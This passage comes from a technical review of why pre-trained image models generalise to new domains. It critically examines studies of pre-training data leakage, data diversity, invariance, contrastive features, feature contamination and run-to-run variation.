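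In the original DomainBed comparison, however, ERM's good results against invariance objectives on sketches and cartoons did not depend on having seen such images in pre-training. The networks started from ImageNet, which contains about 1% renditions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with and without its non-natural images and found no significant difference on any test.

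Han Yu and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that ImageNet pre-training leaks information about any target domain that consists of photographs. They compared linear probing, which relies on the pre-trained features, with fine-tuning, which relies more on the source domains. With an ImageNet-pre-trained ResNet-50, linear probing did better on OfficeHome, at 67.9% against 65.5%, and slightly better on the photographs in PACS. On PACS sketches it did far worse, at 45.9% against 77.1%. In most cases, the more a target domain resembled ImageNet, the better linear probing did relative to fine-tuning.

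They recommend starting from random weights or self-supervised pre-training, and testing each trained model on several target domains at once. With several targets, a researcher who tunes on target data, openly or not, cannot fit the settings to just one. In one test on NICO++, a dataset of photographs with different backgrounds and conditions, choosing settings on target data gained 1.26 points with one target domain and 0.72 with three.

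The next table shows how eight of the ten tested algorithms performed under the old protocol and with two kinds of self-supervised pre-training. The scores are mean accuracy (%) across PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, DomainNet and NICO++. Fishr is a newer invariance method.

| Algorithm | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | Vision transformer, MoCo-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAD | 72.9 | 69.0 | 73.8 |
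| CORAL | 70.9 | 67.8 | 71.9 |
| Fishr | 70.2 | 65.4 | 71.8 |
| SagNet | 70.2 | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| ERM | 69.6 | 65.7 | 71.8 |
| RSC | 69.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 |
| IRM | 67.5 | 65.5 | 71.6 |
| MMD | 65.8 | 65.9 | 67.0 |

Invariance objectives do not consistently pull ahead of ERM once the leaked labels are gone, although they should if those labels had been hiding the objectives' benefit. CORAL's lead over ERM grew from 1.3 to 2.1 points with MoCo-v2 but shrank to 0.1 with MoCo-v3. Fishr lost its lead in both cases. IRM nearly caught up with ERM, mostly because of DomainNet, but Yu and colleagues trained for longer there because 5,000 steps had not been enough for the loss to converge. SWAD, which has no invariance penalty, came first throughout.

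Yu and colleagues support their recommendation with rank correlations. The ranking of algorithms trained from scratch agreed better with the two self-supervised rankings (0.58 and 0.60) than with the old ranking (0.26). With only ten algorithms, a correlation must reach about 0.65 to differ significantly from zero, so these correlations are weak evidence. Many ranks also depend on tiny differences. With the vision transformer, six algorithms scored between 71.6% and 72.0%.

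Self-supervised pre-training probably does not remove the leak either. MoCo learns from the same ImageNet photographs, so it has also seen the photographic domain. Linear probing on its features reaches only 43.4% on OfficeHome, against 57.3% for fine-tuning, but this may only be because features learned without labels are less neatly arranged by class. The recommendation to use several target domains is better supported.

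Yu and colleagues write that anyone who wants the highest accuracy on new data should use the most powerful pre-trained model available. They intend their protocol for measuring what an algorithm learns from the source domains.

Retraining CLIP without a domain costs too much for most researchers, so Son and colleagues trained an existing CLIP model to unlearn DomainNet's styles. They trained a small classifier to tell DomainNet images from random noise, and trained CLIP's image encoder to make the two indistinguishable. They also continued ordinary training on captioned images to preserve the model's other abilities. Zero-shot accuracy fell from 12.1% to 0.3% on quick line drawings, but only from 57.9% to 45.5% on sketches. It also fell from 80.5% to 73.3% on DomainNet's photographs and from 54.2% to 48.8% on ImageNet, so the procedure removed some general ability along with the styles.

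In this experiment, DANN did worse than ordinary fine-tuning both with the original CLIP model and after the forgetting step. Reducing the contamination therefore did not make the standard form of invariance competitive, though the reduction was only partial. None of these studies runs the cleanest test, which would apply an invariance penalty to a large model pre-trained without the target domain, such as one trained on LAION-Natural.

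### Finding domains that are still new

*LAION-C* (2025) avoids contamination in another way, by testing models on six types of artificial distortion designed to be unfamiliar even to those trained on web-scale data. The best models now match or beat the best human observers on these images. This is evidence that some of large models' robustness does not come from having seen the test domain, though we may not be able to infer much from artificial distortions about performance on images from a new hospital or camera.

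For data that arrive over time, such as electricity use or prices, testing a model only on observations made after its training ended is not enough to show that it is robust to new domains. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) evaluates large pre-trained forecasting models on data newer than the models and finds that their advantage still depended on which domains had been in the training data. The advantage was largest in the domain that made up most of one model's pre-training corpus. Using later data ensures that a model has not memorised the test observations, but it may still have trained on a lot of similar data from the same domain. The paper recommends holding out whole domains, which is possible only if developers disclose what their models trained on.

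## Why pre-trained features carry over to new domains

Much of CLIP's accuracy on sketches comes from having sketches in its training data, but pre-training can also help when its data excludes the test domain. For example, pre-training only on ImageNet's classes of inanimate objects makes networks much more robust at recognising wild animals at new camera traps. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' extrapolation theorem shows how pre-trained weights can persist through fine-tuning, but not why those weights should suit a domain that was absent from both stages of training.

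### More data or more varied data

One possible explanation is that pre-training data are more varied than the data for a single task. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) by changing only the pre-training data. They pre-trained standard image networks on altered versions of ImageNet or iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, and then fine-tuned them on iWildCam's 129,809 training images. Networks pre-trained on ImageNet lie well above the line for networks trained from scratch on iWildCam. If a property of the pre-training data is important to that advantage, removing it should bring the networks closer to the line.

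| Pre-training data | Effective robustness at new cameras |
|---|---|
| 25,000 images | Lower than with the full dataset, but well above training from scratch |
| 5,000 images | About the same as training from scratch |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 232 | Slightly lower |
| ImageNet's 1,000 classes merged into 5 | Clearly lower, but above training from scratch |
| Only object classes, compared with only animal classes | About the same |
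| Four times as many classes, with a quarter of the images in each | No change |
| 4 kinds of object in each broad class, compared with 12 | No change |
| Fractals instead of photographs | Much lower, but above training from scratch |
| 150,000 images from Stable Diffusion, compared with as many photographs | About the same |

Ramanujan and colleagues conclude that the amount of data matters most, and suspect that further diversity adds little once the images and labels are varied enough. But more data also seems to help only up to a point. CLIP models pre-trained on 400 million image-text pairs fell on the same iWildCam line as networks pre-trained on ImageNet. In a separate test, increasing CLIP's training set from 10 million to 100 million pairs did not significantly change its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 or ImageNet-Sketch.

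Ramanujan and colleagues tested only a narrow range of diversity. Their least varied dataset, with 4 kinds of object per broad class, still had 64 kinds in total, and they did not vary the style of the pictures. Kempf and colleagues varied the style, and adding four other styles raised CLIP's accuracy on sketches by more than ten percentage points.

The results also depend on the task. For most pairs of DomainNet styles, ImageNet pre-training gave no clear effective robustness. It did give effective robustness to networks fine-tuned on infographics and tested on sketches, but merging the ImageNet classes into 232 groups removed nearly all of that benefit. On iWildCam, the same merging had made little difference. Ramanujan and colleagues leave open which property of a shift determines whether pre-training helps.

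Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, found a larger role for the number of classes. They trained 64 networks, most of them on 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted linear probes to the features of every layer, 8,604 probes in all. Each probe learned to classify either the training dataset or one of eight others, such as flowers, aircraft or ImageNet-R. In many networks, accuracy on the other datasets peaked at a middle layer and then fell, because the later layers compress the features. The share of accuracy that survives is

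retained share = 100 · (probe accuracy at the last feature layer) / (highest probe accuracy at any layer)

The number of training classes affected this share most, probably because a network that only has to separate ten classes can discard almost everything about an image that doesn't help tell them apart. Augmentation had the next largest effect, with random crops and flips raising the share from 64% to 78% on average. Harun and colleagues also tested widely used networks pre-trained on the full ImageNet, and only the ResNet-50, DomainBed's standard backbone, lost accuracy in its later layers. It may therefore transfer less well than other networks of similar ImageNet accuracy.

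The two studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Harun and colleagues varied the number of classes between 10 and 100 in their controlled test, and Ramanujan and colleagues also saw a clear loss when they merged ImageNet into 17 classes or fewer. The studies also measured different things. Harun and colleagues fitted each probe to labelled images from the new dataset, which shows whether the features contain useful information, but not whether a classifier trained on one domain would work on another. Fine-tuning their networks on iWildCam and testing them at new cameras would show whether the number of classes also affects robustness.

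### Invariance without an invariance objective

Large datasets show the same kinds of object from many angles and in many colours, so a network could learn to ignore these differences without a penalty. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, measured how far networks do this. They gave each network an image and an altered copy, and computed

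effective invariance = √(p · p′) if both predictions name the same class, and 0 otherwise

where p and p′ are the network's confidence in its two predictions. If it is 90% confident about the original and 40% confident about the copy, and names the same class, the score is √0.36 = 0.6.

Deng and colleagues computed this invariance score for 150 networks, using rotated and greyscale copies of the images, and averaged it over each of eight ImageNet test sets. The correlation between a network's invariance and its accuracy (on a logit scale) was at least 0.84 on every test set they report. Networks trained on more data than ImageNet tended to be both more invariant and more accurate.

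The correlation between invariance and accuracy does not show that invariance causes accuracy. A network that classifies both an image and its rotated copy correctly must give the same answer to both, so greater accuracy could raise the invariance score. More training data could also improve accuracy and invariance separately. Confidence alone does not explain the correlation, because it was much less correlated with accuracy on the shifted test sets than invariance was.

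Deng and colleagues compared two ways of acquiring invariance, using 14 ResNet-50 networks trained with heavy augmentation and three trained on more real images. The augmented networks followed the general trend between invariance and accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and ImageNet-R, but not on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs. The three networks trained on more data followed the trend on all three test sets and had relatively high invariance and accuracy. Deng and colleagues tentatively conclude that more data works better than augmentation.

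The comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because one side has only three networks. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Other ResNet-50 networks trained on the same ImageNet images probably make many of the same errors, whatever augmentation they used, which gives an advantage to networks that learned from other images. Five of the 14 augmented networks had also undergone adversarial training, which often lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

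### Domains linked but not merged

Predictions can be invariant even if the features are not. Contrastive pre-training on unlabelled images, as in MoCo, trains a model to give altered copies of the same image similar features and different images dissimilar ones. Shen, Jones and colleagues argue in *Connect, Not Collapse* (2022) that the resulting features can keep two domains far apart and still transfer between them, as long as the alterations create enough links between the domains. For example, a tight greyscale crop of a clock photograph may resemble a crop of a clock sketch.

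Their simplest example has four kinds of image: sketches and photographs of clocks and butterflies. Only the sketches have labels. If one altered copy of an image looks like a clock sketch, the other copy looks like

- a clock sketch with probability ρ
- a clock photograph, which changes only the domain, with probability α
- a butterfly sketch, which changes only the class, with probability β
- a butterfly photograph, which changes both, with probability γ.

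The same probabilities apply from the other three starting points. These probabilities are the link weights in a graph whose nodes are the four kinds of image. The graph has four patterns (its eigenvectors), each with a strength (its eigenvalue), and a network with room for three features learns the three strongest patterns. The table gives the strengths for two sets of illustrative probabilities, both with ρ = 0.6 and β = 0.2.

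| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength | α = 0.15, γ = 0.05 | α = 0.05, γ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | + | + | + | + | ρ + α + β + γ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Domain | + | + | − | − | ρ + β − α − γ | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Class | + | − | + | − | ρ + α − β − γ | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reversed class | + | − | − | + | ρ + γ − α − β | 0.3 | 0.5 |

With α = 0.15, the network drops the reversed pattern. A classifier trained on sketches can then tell clocks from butterflies only by the class pattern, which has the same sign in both domains, so it labels every photograph correctly. The features still separate sketches from photographs perfectly, but this doesn't reduce accuracy because the classifier doesn't use the domain pattern. With α = 0.05, the network drops the class pattern, so the classifier has to rely on the reversed one and labels every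 photograph incorrectly.

Transfer therefore requires that an alteration most likely changes neither the class nor the domain, and that changing only the class and changing only the domain are each more likely than changing both (α and β both greater than γ). Shen and colleagues prove a general version for many classes and random links between individual images. In this version, the error on the target domain shrinks as the number of images grows, even though a linear classifier can still identify the domain from the features.

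In one set of experiments, networks were pre-trained contrastively on unlabelled images from the source and target domains, then fine-tuned on labelled source images. Their average target accuracy across 12 pairs of DomainNet styles was 44.9%, against 45.8% for DANN and 37.7% for ERM with the same augmentations. The contrastive features did almost as well as DANN's although they were less invariant. A classifier trained to tell two domains apart could do so more easily with the contrastive features, making errors on 8% of images, compared with 14% for DANN's.

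The best evidence for the theory comes from an experiment that weakened the links between domains. On Living-17, Shen and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the two domains, then pre-trained only on the images it classified most easily, which removed the images most likely to connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4% to 16% lower than after pre-training on random subsets of the same size.

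All these networks had trained on unlabelled images from the target domain, so the experiments test domain adaptation. They do not test domain generalisation, where the links would have to come from other images in the pre-training data. Shen and colleagues also note that contrastive pre-training does not perform well on iWildCam, perhaps because the links are too weak. Supervised ImageNet pre-training helps a great deal on that dataset, so links between the task's own domains cannot be the only reason that pre-training works. *Connect Later* (2024) reports that pre-training with generic augmentations gave inconsistent results on new domains, and that targeted augmentations during fine-tuning made better use of the pre-trained features. This suggests that generic augmentations often fail to create the right links.

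If pre-trained features transfer because they are invariant to domain, removing the remaining domain information should improve them. If they transfer because class and domain lie along separate directions, removing that information should make little difference, and a penalty on the whole backbone could harm the features. Son and colleagues' results favour the second explanation, since DANN did worse than ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP, while requiring only the classifier to be invariant to style did better. A cleaner test would be to freeze a pre-trained backbone, remove the directions that identify the domain, refit the classifier on the source domains and test it on a new one.

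### What training from scratch gets wrong

Another possible explanation for the benefit of pre-training is that it avoids a fault in ordinary training. The fault usually proposed is reliance on spurious correlations. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a different one, in which a network learns features that are uncorrelated with the label.

In their theoretical setting, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input is a sum of core and background features:

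x = y · Σ zⱼmⱼ (core) + Σ zⱼmⱼ

The mⱼ are perpendicular directions, and the zⱼ are independent random weights. The core features alone can predict the label perfectly. All weights lie between 0 and 1 in training, but the background weights lie between −1 and 0 at test time. The network has one layer of ReLU neurons, each of which outputs w·x if this is positive and 0 otherwise. A fixed output layer adds up the neurons' outputs with positive or negative signs.

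During training, many neurons come to respond almost only to images of one class. An image changes a neuron's weights only if the neuron responds to it, so a neuron for class +1 learns the features of that class's images, including their backgrounds. Images of class −1 have the same backgrounds on average and would push the weights the other way, but the neuron does not respond to them. In a linear network, every neuron responds to every image, so the two effects cancel and the neurons learn almost nothing about the backgrounds.

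Suppose every training image contains one core feature and one background feature, each with weight 0.5. A neuron for class +1 grows equally along both directions, say to weight 1, and outputs 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 for an image of its class. If the background feature changes sign, the output becomes 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The neuron for class −1 also outputs 0 for images of its class, so the network can no longer tell the classes apart. Zhang and colleagues prove that in the general setting the training loss approaches zero while the loss on the shifted data stays large. Their shift is severe, since every background feature changes sign at once.

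To study real networks, Zhang and colleagues trained student networks to reproduce CLIP's features on the task's training images. Each student had the same architecture as its CLIP teacher but started from random weights. The researchers then fitted a linear classifier to each network's features, using the same training images. In the table, the ImageNet rows give the mean over five shifted test sets, and the DomainNet row uses sketches as the target.

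| Task and architecture | Source data, CLIP | Source data, student | Shifted data, CLIP | Shifted data, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.4 | 69.9 | 39.4 | 31.6 |
| ImageNet, much larger ResNet | 80.2 | 79.7 | 60.6 | 48.3 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 79.4 | 73.6 | 57.6 | 37.1 |
| Camelyon17, vision transformer | 98.2 | 98.3 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| DomainNet, ResNet-50 | 87.0 | 77.9 | 82.6 | 64.8 |

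On ImageNet, the students closed only about half the gap in effective robustness between ordinary networks and CLIP. The two ImageNet ResNet students are the most informative, because they matched their teachers on source data and still lost 8 to 12 points more under shift than the teachers did. The transformer student on ImageNet and the DomainNet student had not fully learned to copy their teachers even on source data. This is discouraging for invariance objectives, which also train features only on source images.

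Feature contamination could explain CLIP's advantage over its students, but CLIP had also probably trained on sketches, and the students had not. Zhang and colleagues dismiss this second explanation because CLIP stayed robust after Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed near-duplicates of the test images from the training data. That doesn't rule it out, since most of the renditions remained. A better test would use a teacher trained without renditions, such as the CLIP model trained on LAION-Natural. This teacher should do no better than its student on sketches if the advantage comes from having seen the domain, but it should still do better if training from scratch on a narrow dataset contaminates the student's features.

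Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pre-training on varied data keeps background features but represents them along separate directions, where a linear classifier can ignore them. This would fit the account in *Connect, Not Collapse*. On PACS, a linear classifier identified the domain from the features of a CLIP transformer with 0.06% error and a CLIP ResNet-50 with 0.19% error, compared with 1.02% for a ResNet-50 trained with ERM. The CLIP models were also more accurate on the unseen sketches, at 91.6% for the transformer and 85.7% for the ResNet-50, compared with 76.5% for the ERM network. But since a linear classifier can also identify the domain from the ERM network's features 99% of the time, this is weak evidence that pre-training made the difference.

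### Same data, similar loss, different features

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found that pre-training runs on the same data differed greatly in how well they transferred in an artificial task, which suggests that the data alone does not determine the features. They pre-trained a small transformer 278 times on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. Each city appeared only as a code, so the network had to learn the cities' locations from the statements. The runs differed only in their initial weights and the order of the data.

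Yang and Park then fine-tuned every network to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In the fine-tuning examples, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test questions mixed the two regions. Although the runs had final pre-training losses within 5% of one another, their accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Median accuracy on new questions within one region was 89%, which gave little indication of how poorly the networks would do on mixed questions.

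Experiments that alter the features support a causal explanation. Supplying each city's true coordinates inside the network raised accuracy on mixed questions from 17% to 90%, while supplying shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. Yang and Park also used ordinary pre-training text to train two networks that transferred poorly to copy the internal features of one that transferred well. After fine-tuning, the two reached 28% and 27% accuracy. Copying the good network's outputs instead left accuracy at about 7%.

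Links formed during pre-training mattered here too. When no pre-training statement connected the two regions, none of 30 fine-tuning runs generalised to mixed questions. Later training on statements that connected them did not help, but copying the features of a network that had learned a joint map did. The failure without connecting statements resembles the loss of accuracy when Shen and colleagues removed the images that connect two domains.

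The synthetic setting limits how far these results generalize. Yang and Park tested no image models, and every city in the test questions had already appeared in pre-training, so the questions combine familiar items in new ways rather than introducing an unfamiliar kind of input. They also report each run's best accuracy during fine-tuning, which amounts to oracle selection. They did reproduce the copying result in Pythia, a family of language models with several public pre-training runs. On questions that require combining two learned facts, copying a strong run's features raised a weak 160-million-parameter model's accuracy from 22% to 40%, compared with 26% for a control that kept the model close to its own original features. Results were similar for a 410-million-parameter model, but at both sizes copying helped only in deep layers.

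Copying features partly worked in both *Feature Contamination* and these experiments, but on different data. Zhang and colleagues' students started from random weights and copied CLIP only on images from the source domains. Yang and Park's networks were already pre-trained and copied on text about all the cities. Training a new student to copy CLIP on a broad sample of web images would help separate the two explanations for the students' losses. If it became as robust as CLIP, the main problem would be the narrow range of images. If it did not, part of the problem would be how networks learn from random weights.

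It is unclear how much image models vary by chance from one pre-training run to the next. In Ramanujan and colleagues' experiments, networks with different architectures, each pre-trained separately on ImageNet, fell close to a single line on iWildCam. They would have scattered widely if they had differed as much as Yang and Park's runs did. Pre-training one image network many times on the same data, and fine-tuning each copy on several shifts, would measure this variation directly.
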